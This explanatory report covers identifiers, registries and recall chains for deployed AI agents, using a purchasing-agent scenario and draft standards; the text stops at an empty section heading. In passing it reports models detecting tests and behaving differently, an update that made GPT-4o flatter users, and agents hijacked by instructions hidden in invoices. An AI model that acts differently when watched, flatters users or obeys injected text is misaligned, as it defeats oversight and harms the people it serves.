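# Identifiers, Registries and Recalls for Deployed AI Agents and Robots

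## What identifiers, registries and recalls are meant to do

Identifiers, registries and recalls are ways of keeping track of a product after it has left its maker. An identifier distinguishes one unit from another, a registry links the identifier to whoever is responsible for the unit, and a recall uses both to find faulty units and fix them. US law applies such rules to road vehicles and medical devices. Governments have begun to extend identifiers and registries to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human help. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a Chinese national standard that gives agents a digital identity. An Estonian government draft proposes an "agent code". According to *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026), the code would be kept in a shared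 register so that authorities could check whom an agent is acting for.

### AI agents and the people behind them

A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent also acts. Estonia's economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gives everyday examples: agents go through emails, review bank balances, or look for a cheaper flight, pick the seat and pay with card details the user has handed over. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. That definition leaves borderline products open to argument. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore used more practical criteria for its survey of 30 widely used agents. A system had to make at least three tool calls on its own (requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a payment service) and be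 able to change things on a computer as well as read them. It also had to plan towards a broad goal and cope with incomplete instructions.

Several parties usually stand behind one agent. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer runs it for users, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT Agent. Often the work is more divided. The business-software company HubSpot offers a product called Breeze, which lets customers set up their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. OpenAI and HubSpot then share the developer's role, HubSpot is also the deployer, and the customer is the principal, who also chooses what the agent may do without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business user fully controls or sees what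 the other has contributed.

An instance is a single running copy of an AI system, with its own user, instructions and history. Two instances of the same version can behave quite differently because their users have told them different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

### Why oversight is harder after release

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, starts from the limits of those tests. Most testing takes place in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. The same input can produce different outputs, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

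Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which an AI agent's good results in one office were poor evidence of how the same software would perform in another. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and lost money. Months later Anthropic repeated the trial in its own offices with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results improved substantially. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved a great deal since these trials.

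The software and how it is used also change after release, in ways that a pre-release test report does not describe. Developers update the model, sometimes with little notice to the businesses that depend on it. Deployers connect new tools and principals grant new permissions, so an agent that could only read invoices in March may be able to pay them in April. Users start more copies. Many agents run in the background for long periods, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with nobody watching the individual steps.

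*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) finds that regulators have converged on duties that apply after release, such as the monitoring and serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue, however, that the Act still relies largely on information filed before a system reaches the market, and that regulators may not be able to tell from periodic updates what an agent is doing now.

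### Three definitions

An identifier is a string that refers to exactly one thing. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early proposal for AI, attaches identifiers to instances and links each one to "attributes", which are any useful facts about the instance, such as its deployer, its safety documentation, past incidents, or other agents it has started. The proposal is modelled on aircraft tail numbers, which inspectors can use to find a particular plane's maintenance and incident history. An identifier could also refer to a whole model version or to a physical robot, and the choice of level greatly affects what anyone can later find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can trace an action to one of many otherwise identical copies.

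A registry is a maintained list that links identifiers to facts about the things identified and to whoever answers for them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an identifier alone may establish only that some AI agent took part in an activity. Registration can add the name of a legal person who is answerable for it, which an injured party needs to know.

A recall is the correction, disabling or removal of units already in use because of a defect. The legal meaning is wider than the everyday sense of sending something back. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a "correction", which deals with the problem where the device is, from a "removal", which takes the device elsewhere. Both can count as recalls. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists adjusting a device's settings, relabelling it and monitoring patients among the possible actions,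 and gives the example of a recalled artificial hip, which may stay in the patient if taking it out would be riskier.

FDA guidance distinguishes recalls from enhancements, since a manufacturer may improve a design even when nothing is wrong with the devices already sold. The classification affects the company's duties and how closely the regulator oversees it.

### The recall chain

A recall protects people only if six steps work. The practices of the FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, show what each step involves.

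1. **Identify the units.** Somebody must be able to tell which units share the suspect part, design or software. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* advises firms to code their products and keep distribution records for longer than the products' expected life. Where a company cannot tell which individual devices have the fault, it may have to recall the entire lot or model.
2. **Notice the defect.** Separate failures have to come together in one place before anyone sees a common cause. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, the agency's experts review every complaint about an alleged safety problem, and no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation.
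3. **Decide to act.** The company or the regulator has to judge that the risk justifies a recall. For devices, the FDA considers whether injuries have already happened, how serious and how likely further harm is, and which groups of people face it.
4. **Reach each unit.** Vehicle manufacturers combine their own sales records with state registration records to find the current owners, and must write to them within 60 days of telling NHTSA of a recall decision.
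5. **Fix it.** This can mean repair, replacement, a changed setting or destruction.
6. **Confirm the fix.** The FDA asks recalling firms for status reports, generally every two to four weeks, that include how many customers have not responded. A recall plan also sets how many customers the firm must contact to check that they received the notice and acted on it, anywhere from all of them to none.

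The codes and records have to exist before anything goes wrong, because nobody can add a serial number to a unit that is already lost.

A recall can fail at any step. If nobody notices the defect or nobody decides to act, no unit gets fixed, however good the records are. Identifying, reaching and fixing units can each fail partially, and the losses multiply. If a company can identify 90% of the affected units, reaches 90% of those, and fixes 90% of the ones it reaches, only about 73 units in 100 are corrected. Without confirmation, nobody knows that the other 27 are still defective.

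A developer could carry out all six steps in private, and customers would have to take its word for the outcome. The test of meaningful oversight is therefore whether someone outside the developer, who might be a regulator, a deployer, a bank or the principal, can find the affected agents, have them corrected in time, and check that it happened. The developer can still do some of the work. In device recalls the firm ordinarily makes the effectiveness checks itself, but the FDA can ask for the names of customers who did not respond, and the FDA decides when the recall is over. What counts as "in time" depends on how fast the harm accumulates. Sixty days may be tolerable for a letter about a part that seldom fails, but it is a long time for software that moves money every morning.

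### A purchasing agent that pays forged invoices

Suppose 100,000 copies of a purchasing agent, version 4.2, are running. Each copy works for a different business, comparing incoming invoices with orders and paying the ones that match. The agent usually does this well, but sometimes it pays a forged invoice that carries a real supplier's name and a fraudster's bank details.

The business that lost the money would probably notice, but perhaps only weeks later, when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. To that business, the loss would look like an isolated fraud. A bank might see several customers paying the same suspicious account without realising that the same software had ordered the payments. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that six presented themselves to websites much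 as a person's browser would. The developer is best placed to connect the cases, provided that the complaints reach it. Research cited by Rao and colleagues suggests that this can seldom be assumed, because a model's developer may not know how customers use the model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on.

The business would presumably first call the company that sold it the agent. But the fault could lie in the underlying model, the seller's instructions to it, an invoice-reading tool from a third company, or the business's own approval settings. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", and note that toolmakers often fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. One expert at the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

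Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service has received the agent's ID, which identifies the deployer to notify. The deployer sees several reports about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down and tell its user. This is plausible for one misbehaving agent, although they concede that a deployer might not respond. Version 4.2 is a harder case, because a hundred victims could each complain about a different instance and no ID would appear twice. The deployer could see the pattern only if the ID identified the version as well as the instance. The simple format that Chan and colleagues propose would do this, since its first half is shared by every instance of a system and its second half is unique to one.

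A bank could block payments from one copy, the deployer could stop that copy or all the copies it runs, and the developer could withdraw the version. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them, while four that could run autonomously had none. Some business platforms offered only a choice between stopping every agent and withdrawing the deployment. Stopping all 100,000 copies would also halt genuine payments, leaving suppliers unpaid. The FDA similarly asks companies planning a recall to consider whether essential products will remain available. It might be better to remove only the agents' permission to pay bank accounts they have not paid before. Returning to version 4.1 might prevent new losses if that version does not have the same fault, but it would not recover money already sent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback needs a safe earlier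 state and that some actions cannot be undone.

### Why medical devices and vehicles are the comparison

Medical devices and road vehicles come closer than most products to having the whole chain in place. US and EU law require a unique device identifier (UDI) on most medical devices, and every road vehicle carries a 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN). Recalls were among the reasons for both. The US rule on VINs in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) names more accurate and efficient recall campaigns as part of its purpose, and FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System* lists better management of recalls and quicker identification of problem devices. FDA also warns that the full benefits depend on hospitals, insurers and others using the codes. Each field has a regulator that can order a recall if a company will not start one, and years of measured results to compare with the expected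 benefits. The legal idea of a defect also applies fairly well to AI agents. NHTSA describes a safety defect as a problem that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture, and a faulty software version affects a group of agents in much the same way.

Two differences complicate the comparison. The first is that users can copy software, and software can copy itself, at almost no cost. A carmaker knows how many cars it has built, but the number of affected agents may change during a recall, because a new instance can start whenever a user opens a session and one agent can start others. When people run agents on their own hardware, there may be no deployer keeping count.

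The second difference is that a developer can often correct software remotely. A deployer that runs every copy on its own servers might replace them all in an afternoon. This could make the fifth step of the chain far easier than it is for a car or a hip implant. But remote correction also makes a recall hard to tell from a routine update. If version 4.3 replaces version 4.2 overnight without notice, the businesses that used 4.2 have no reason to check their past payments for forged invoices.

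## What counts as one agent

When version 4.3 of the purchasing agent replaces version 4.2, the business using it would probably say it still has the same agent, while the developer would say it has shipped a new one. Anyone who issues identifiers has to choose one of these answers or accommodate both. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how unsettled the matter is by asking whether Anthropic, when it aligns "Claude", is aligning the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the system runs as millions of instances.

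Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a set of AI entities that pursue the same goals, so that the law could penalise the right one. A recall needs thin identity, so that somebody receives the notice, and a record of what each agent consists of. It doesn't need thick identity, because its purpose is to repair a fault rather than to deter anyone.

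### From model weights to robots

The most basic unit is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify them exactly. Products that run the same weights share any faults training left there, so a regulator with model-level identifiers could find every product that contains a faulty model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two products with the same weights have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently in use. It adds that a model card, a developer's description of a model, does not prove that the model running is the one described.

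A model version is a release that the developer identifies by a name and a number or date. Customers can use these to identify which release to stop using. The name alone is not specific enough. Chan and colleagues, for example, distinguish incidents with the 9 April 2024 version of GPT-4 from incidents with all versions of GPT-4.

A system is a model plus the instructions, tools and memory that make it a product. The purchasing agent's "4.2" is a system version, covering a language model, the seller's instructions and an invoice reader. If the model is sound but the invoice reader misses altered bank details, a search by system version would find the affected products, while a search by model would also return many unrelated ones.

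A deployment is the system as one customer has set it up, with that customer's permissions and approval limits. At this level, an investigator can find out who allowed the agent to pay new suppliers without asking. Otsuka and colleagues think most identity-related weaknesses arise here, because an attacker can tamper with the instructions or steal credentials without touching the model. They cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When agents share a key, an investigator can't tell from its log which agent made a request.

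An instance's code shows which running copy acted. A robot also needs a separate code on its body to show which machine was present, because the body may last for years while the software changes every month. The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), addresses a similar problem with scanners and other machines that have exchangeable parts. The manufacturer must put the machine's code on the assembly least likely to be exchanged, and any component sold as a device in its own right gets its own code.

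### Instances, ancestors and descendants

Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. An instance is roughly one chat session. If the user asks for a second reply to the same message, the second reply starts a new instance, because the two conversations can then develop independently. They define instances this way because a problem in one conversation does not, by default, cause problems in another.

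The definition leaves out memory, as the paper acknowledges. An agent that keeps notes between sessions still acts on things it learned in earlier context windows. An appendix gives a more general definition, under which an instance is an initial user and a history of interaction, starting when the system first loads for that user. A purchasing agent that has worked for one business since January would then be one instance, however many context windows it has used.

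The appendix also covers instances started from a copy of another instance's history, called "branches", and instances made when software combines two histories, called "merges". Chan and colleagues would give each a new identifier, because the originals can keep running alongside it. The new identifier would link to the instance's ancestors and to any descendants it creates.

The paper illustrates the links with an agent that a user sets up to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several subagents, perhaps with different deployers, and each gives its own ID to the telephone company, which stores it in its call records. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from a subagent back to the original agent and its user. Tracing network addresses might lead to the same person, so the paper claims only that IDs could save time.

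The links are easy to break. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and the deployer would have to compare the contents of that user's sessions to notice, a check proposed only for high-stakes settings. Deployers also cannot see an agent that a user assembles at home from the outputs of two instances.

### A code in two parts

Medical device law also has to identify both the product and the individual unit, and it puts both in one code. Under the US rules, *Unique Device Identification* (eCFR, 2013), a unique device identifier (UDI) starts with a device identifier, which identifies the company and the version or model. A production identifier can follow, with details such as the lot or serial number when the label carries them. European law has the same two parts, and states that "unique" does not imply a serial number for every unit. It requires serial numbers for active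 implants, such as pacemakers, but accepts lot numbers for other implants.

The system-and-instance format that Chan and colleagues propose is more specific than the European unique device identifier (UDI) for medical software, in which the production identifier refers to the software release. Two hospitals' copies of the same release would therefore ordinarily have the same UDI.

The purchasing agent shows why both halves matter. Suppose a bank's record of a fraudulent payment includes the code 4.2:83017, and the fault lies in the invoice reader that comes with version 4.2. To recall the faulty agents, the developer must find every agent whose code begins with 4.2, including the many that have not yet received a forged invoice. The instance numbers in complaints would identify only agents that had already lost money.

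An investigator looking into one of those losses needs to identify copy 83017. Its history could show which invoice it read, what its owner had told it to approve, and whether an attacker had hidden instructions in an email. The version number isn't enough, because 100,000 agents share it and most of them did nothing wrong. The investigator also needs to know which version the copy was running when it made the payment, since it may have been updated to 4.3 afterward. Chan and colleagues suggest that future identifiers might refer to an instance during a specific period.

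Instance numbers can also show that a recall of the whole version would be a mistake. If all the losses come from copies connected to one email service, withdrawing version 4.2 would stop payments at thousands of unaffected businesses. A device maker can use lot numbers to recall part of a product line. The nearest equivalent for agents is a list of components. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an "agent bill of materials" that would name, among other things, the underlying models and the agent's provider. Chan and colleagues propose that a company building on another's system pass on the supplier's ID or link to it.

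### Which changes need a new identifier

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) takes the owner's side of the argument about version 4.3 and goes further. It defines a persistent agent by its identity record (*I*), its memory (*M*), and a "body" (*B*) of code, prompts and tools. The model and the server are replaceable. An agent that moves to a different model remains the same agent if *I* and *B* keep their versions and *M* continues from its earlier state. In the paper's tests, one agent kept its identity, memory and old task numbers through a change of server and a switch from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude.

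The owner's permanent code is useful for following an agent's history, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves the same after its components change. This matters in a recall because the agent may have acquired a faulty model last week, or got rid of one. A regulator who wants to find a defect also needs a code that changes when the components do.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Arbel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, after which the model's responses aimed to please users, including by validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. A complaint that mentioned only "GPT-4o" would not have shown whether it concerned the model before or after the update. Documents can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card, its published description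 of the model.

One proposal requires a new system identifier when the underlying model changes. It also suggests that a saved instance should keep its ID when the user reloads it. These rules conflict if the deployer has replaced the model before the reload. The simplest solution is to change the system half of the ID and keep the instance half.

If every small edit received a new version number, complaints about one fault would be spread over dozens of codes, and a developer could leave a bad record behind by issuing a trivial release. European Union law requires a new device identifier for medical software after a change to its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, such as a new or modified algorithm. Bug fixes, security patches and other minor revisions require only a new production identifier. If the same rule applied to AI agents, almost every model update would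 probably need a new version code.

The company that makes a change usually decides whether it counts as major or minor. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), guidance from a body of EU member states' representatives, leaves the assessment to manufacturers. The eCFR likewise defines a version by limits that the labelling company sets. A developer may prefer to call a change minor, but a supposed bug fix could be what made an agent accept forged invoices. The European rule has the advantage that even a minor revision changes part of the identifier, so an outsider can later compare the revision's date with a rise in complaints.

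Whether a change needs a new identifier is separate from whether it needs permission. The FDA can authorise planned changes to an AI-enabled device in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. The agency still recommends that the manufacturer tell users about the changes, for example through a version history.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message, can change an agent as much as a new model can. If the seller rewrites the prompt for all its customers, the agent should get a new version number. If one business edits its own copy, the version is still 4.2 and the edit belongs in the record of that deployment. Without that record, a business that had deleted the rule "ask before paying a new account" would look the same as one that had kept it. Giving the copy a new instance number after each edit would let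 the business separate the agent from its past by changing a word. Zhao and Zhao treat a changed prompt as a new revision of the same agent, which avoids both problems.

Memory is harder to use for deciding what counts as one agent because people can copy it. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but whose identity is stored entirely in files outside the model. In every session, software gives the model a document containing a fixed statement of identity and eleven values, together with relevant memories. Anyone who copied those files could presumably start a second Ada.

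When an agent's files are copied, any identifier in them is copied too. Zhao and Zhao propose letting only one copy act as the agent at a time, and locking out the old copy before the new one starts. They concede that this does not restrain a malicious copy that has its own working credentials. If both copies are meant to run, each needs its own instance number, or the payments of two businesses will be recorded in one history.

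The new number also needs a link to the old one. Suppose a fraudster gets the purchasing agent to store a false bank account for a real supplier, and the business then copies that agent's memory to its 40 branch offices. The fault is not in version 4.2, and correcting the first agent would leave 40 others paying the fraudster. Searching by version would not identify the affected agents, which are the first instance and its descendants.

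A fork is a copy that continues under separate control, such as a system that a customer fine-tunes, or trains further, on its own data. Chan and colleagues would give the fine-tuned system a new system identifier linked to the original's. If it kept the old identifier, a recall for a fault that arose in fine-tuning would also affect the original's users. If it had a new identifier but no link, a recall of the original could miss the fork even though the fork had inherited the fault. As long as the links survive, a recall does not depend on which copy counts as the original, a question that Arbel and colleagues list among the obstacles to identifying AIs.

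A sale can also break the link between an agent and its record. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a proposed internet protocol whose first draft expired in November 2026, makes an agent's ID permanent but requires a new one when the owner changes. The agent would keep its old faults under the new ID, so the registry would need to link the two IDs. US medical device law similarly requires a company that relabels a device to assign a new device identifier and keep a record of how it relates to the old one.

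Some subagents exist too briefly to be registered individually. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself, along with some cheaper agents based on another company's model, to speed up an internet connection. Three months later, the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but the cheaper agents no longer exist. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that works for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Creating a full registry entry might take longer than a 20-millisecond agent lasts. But if a subagent were identified only by its parent's ID code, a recall of the cheaper model would miss it.

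Otsuka and colleagues point to existing cloud systems that issue short-lived certificates to running processes and can tell thousands of them apart without enrolling each one. *AIP* (2026) objects that these systems need dedicated infrastructure, which does not suit agents that exist only briefly. The paper also finds that the two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other have no way to record that one agent has delegated a task to another. A workable compromise might be for the parent agent to issue each subagent a number under its own, record which model it uses, and keep that record after the subagent stops running. Hood would also give each action that changes something its own number, stored with the agent's ID and the request that led to it. An investigator could then trace a payment to the subagent that made it, even if the subagent had stopped running months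 before.

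## How an agent proves which agent it is

An investigator can use a payment record to find the right agent only if the code in it is genuine. A bank that receives a payment request sees only a message, whereas a mechanic who reads a VIN has the car in front of them. Programs usually give their name in a header, a short block of text at the start of a web request, and whoever writes the program decides what the header contains. A fraudster can type "4.2:83017" there as easily as the purchasing agent's developer. Chan and colleagues warn that any attacker could mimic such a name.

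To be useful as evidence, an identifier needs a binding, a technical link that makes it hard to attach to any agent but the one it was issued for. Access keys aren't enough to identify an agent, because several agents may share one, and a key for one service can't identify the agent to another.

### Three ways to fake an identity

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that a binding must withstand. The simplest is tampering, in which someone alters the ID on its way to the service. An attacker on the office network might change 83017 to 83018, so that a fraudulent payment appears in another business's history. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, prevents this between two computers, but if the request passes through a third company's server, that company can still alter the ID.

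In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. Companies can counter this by digitally signing the IDs they issue and having a trusted third party confirm which signing key is theirs.

Instance spoofing means using one agent's genuine ID for a different agent. Encryption and the issuer's signature don't prevent this, because the ID is real and unaltered. Preventing it requires tying the ID to each message the agent sends. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and other content, as an example of how to do this.

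Instance spoofing could do the most damage in a recall, because complaints would build up against an agent that had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations against users who lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. They add that even if all three attacks are stopped, the service must still trust whoever wrote the ID. An honest issuer can link an agent to the wrong safety documents by mistake, and the ID's signature will still be valid.

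### One signed request

Suppose copy 83017 of the purchasing agent asks a bank to pay a supplier €400. Before it can sign anything, its software creates a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays secret and makes signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. The software can keep the private key in an ordinary file or in a security chip that signs messages without releasing the key. The software should never give the language model the private key, because instructions hidden in an invoice might cause the model to output it.

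Next, an issuer such as the deployer or a registry has the software sign a random number to prove that it holds the private key. The issuer also checks who runs the agent, then issues a credential, a signed statement that this public key belongs to 4.2:83017 until a certain time. June minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, record the view that proof of identity has to rest on a credential and not on an identifier alone.

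When the payment is due, the software signs a request that includes the supplier's account number, the amount, the time and a single-use number. The single-use number stops a thief who has recorded the request from using it again.

The bank checks the credential with the issuer's public key and the request with the agent's public key, which is in the credential. It also confirms that the credential is still valid and that the agent is allowed to make this payment. If someone changed the account number after the agent signed the request, the signature won't match. A made-up credential lacks the issuer's signature, and a thief can't use a stolen one without the agent's private key.

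The protection against stolen credentials works only if the bank requires the second signature. Many online services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide registry of agents, requires services to check that the sender holds the matching key each time a credential is used.

Finally, the bank stores the signed request, the credential and the result of its checks. An investigator can then repeat the calculation months later without relying on the bank's account of what the agent sent. How much to store is an open question. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees a global system of codes for organisations, calls for a minimal record that would settle disputes without enabling surveillance.

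### What a valid signature establishes

The bank now knows that the sender held the private key for 4.2:83017 and that the issuer had linked that key to that code, but not whether the sender was running version 4.2. If the deployer upgrades the agent to 4.3 and forgets to replace the credential, its signatures will still pass. A recall of version 4.2 would then wrongly include this agent, and a recall of 4.3 would miss it. Drake states that the proposed credentials do not certify an agent's model, software, behaviour or safety.

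If the purchasing agent is faulty and pays a forged invoice, it still signs with its own key, so the bank's checks all succeed. Malware on the same computer could also send payments. Storing the key in a chip prevents the malware from copying it, but Drake concedes that the malware may still be able to use the chip to sign payments. An owner can also lend an agent's ID to someone else, though Chan and colleagues think many users would hesitate to do so because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation.

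GLEIF's chief executive, Kech, writes in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (2026) that a hardware key can prove that a specific agent is running on a specific device. That holds only if something has also checked the software on the device. One method is measured boot, in which a security chip records fingerprints of the software as the machine starts, so an outsider can compare them with an approved list. An earlier version of Drake's proposal suggests using measured boot to confirm that a surgical robot is running certified firmware.

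Measured boot is much less useful when the model runs on another company's servers. GLEIF describes a service that Anthropic introduced in May 2026, in which an agent's tools run on the customer's systems while the model stays with Anthropic. A chip in the customer's building cannot measure that model. GLEIF lists proving that a running agent matches its authorised configuration as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the "4.2" in a signed request is only as reliable as the deployer's records.

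### Identity from a chip

Drake would give every agent a permanent code of 20 random consonants, which carries no information about its owner or software. The proof behind the code varies in strength. At the two highest levels, the agent's identity depends on a physical security chip or a plug-in security token that the manufacturer has certified, and each chip or token can only ever support one identity. Somebody who wanted a thousand false agents would have to buy a thousand chips or tokens. Lower levels accept keys from a phone's secure enclave, a cloud provider or ordinary software. Some of these keys are hard to steal, but their owners or cloud providers can create as many as they like.

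This would suit robots better than office software. Each robot already has its own hardware, and a buyer could detect a substitute by checking the chip in a newly delivered robot against the manufacturer's list. The 100,000 purchasing agents probably share cloud servers. Registering them at the highest levels would require 100,000 chips or tokens, so most would presumably register with software or cloud keys, and the limit on false identities would not apply to them.

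A bank would also have to trust the registrar, the company that examined the chip and enrolled the agent. Drake admits that a dishonest registrar could pass off software keys as chips and that the central registry could not detect invented chip fingerprints by itself.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. The current version expires on 30 April 2027. The proposal is not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Drake's company, 1id.com, runs a trial service, which had enrolled more than 20 test identities by April 2026. The October version adds a stricter way to enrol chips, and Drake has so far tried it on four chips.

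### Permission passed from person to agent

A bank may care less about which agent is asking than about whether someone entitled to spend the money gave permission. Much of the IETF's work on agents concerns this question. It builds on OAuth, a set of standards that lets a person give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. A second strand, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), deals with how running programs identify themselves to each other. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth and WIMSE to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write it.

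Suppose a finance director lets the purchasing agent pay approved suppliers up to €10,000 a month. The agent starts a subagent to pay the €400 invoice and passes on permission for only that payment. If hidden text in the invoice causes the subagent to try to send €9,000, the bank can see that the request exceeds the subagent's permission and refuse it.

IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual's draft, explains why banks can't yet rely on this. Each step in such a chain should only narrow the permission. But existing tokens usually carry a fixed set of permissions, and often only the issuer's policy prevents a later step from exceeding an earlier one. An outsider who receives the token cannot check this. The problem is harder when the agent works for one company and the service belongs to another, because the companies may not have agreed whose credentials to accept.

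An intact chain would help with a recall because it would show which people and agents were involved in each faulty action, but somebody has to keep the records. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, proposes a shared format from which an investigator could reconstruct the path from a user's request to the final action. In May, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject. The request failed in July, but Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that an AUDIT session took place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco. Engineers use these sessions to discuss whether new work is worth starting, not to approve standards.

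The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further. The WIMSE group adopted it, and a new group draft replaced it in September 2026. Adoption means the group is working on the text, which may still change a great deal. The proposal also has many competitors. One participant at an OAuth meeting in June was tracking more than 70 links about agents and delegation, and said there was too much for one person to read, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

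Flanagan also describes a discussion between the two groups that matters for recalls. OAuth has not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. If the final standards leave this vague, a bank's log might contain a code that could refer to either version 4.2 as a whole or only copy 83017.

### The organisation behind the agent

A chain of permissions has to start with somebody, and a bank may have no way of knowing whether a foreign company's finance director exists. Kech gives the example of an agent that claims to represent a licensed importer in Rotterdam. A hardware key can't show that the importer is real or that the person who authorised the agent had the authority to.

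GLEIF's approach builds on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that more than 3.4 million organisations already have. A digital version, the vLEI, lets an organisation and its officers prove who they are with signed credentials. GLEIF proposes to add an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer would issue to an agent to set out what the agent may do.

In the paper's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit for a set period. The agent sends each instruction to a payment company with three linked credentials, for the officer's company, the officer and the agent's mandate. The payment company checks the whole chain, confirms that the mandate is still valid, and compares the transaction with the limits before carrying it out. The agent never needs to hold the payment company's account credentials.

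GLEIF argues that knowing who controls an agent and what it may do could be enough for now, because agreement on a universal identity for agents may take a long time. This would give a recall a responsible organisation to notify, but would not by itself produce a list of the organisations that run version 4.2. The paper also suggests making a mandate valid only for a particular configuration of the agent. If mandates named the version and somebody kept a searchable copy, a regulator could find the affected businesses. Private individuals would mostly remain outside the system, since a person who sends an agent to book a flight ordinarily has no LEI.

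LEIs are in everyday use, but the Agent Mandate Credential is only a proposal, in a paper that does not necessarily represent GLEIF's official position. GLEIF has not defined the credential's data format, and payment companies have no standard way to check it. It is also undecided whether an agent could pass its mandate to a subagent. The paper's supplier-payment trial is still a concept. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), an Internet-Draft from October, would similarly use vLEI credentials to connect an agent to a company through the company's officers.

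### The surveillance objection

An identifier that always leads to the same agent may also lead to the same person. Flanagan asks what somebody could learn by watching an agent that looks for affordable housing, manages an illness, or seeks a new contract that its owner's current clients don't know about. Websites already track people's visits, but an agent's requests can reveal more because they may include what the person wants and why. For example, a request for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview reveals much more than a visit to an airline's website.

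The main danger is that services could combine what they know. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that follow people between websites, and note that a long-running agent could reveal much about its user's preferences. Even if the ID contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its owner. Chan and colleagues also fear that companies would use this information to rank people and unfairly refuse service to those who resemble past fraudsters. Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier is designed to link an agent's activities, and that it can expose the people behind the agent.

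One response is to ask for identification less often. Chan and colleagues would focus ID requests on large payments and agents that contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services. Drake suggests that an agent could sometimes prove how strong its credentials are without revealing its code. Both approaches would reduce tracking, but a recall requires the code when something has gone wrong.

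### Pseudonyms that a registry can open

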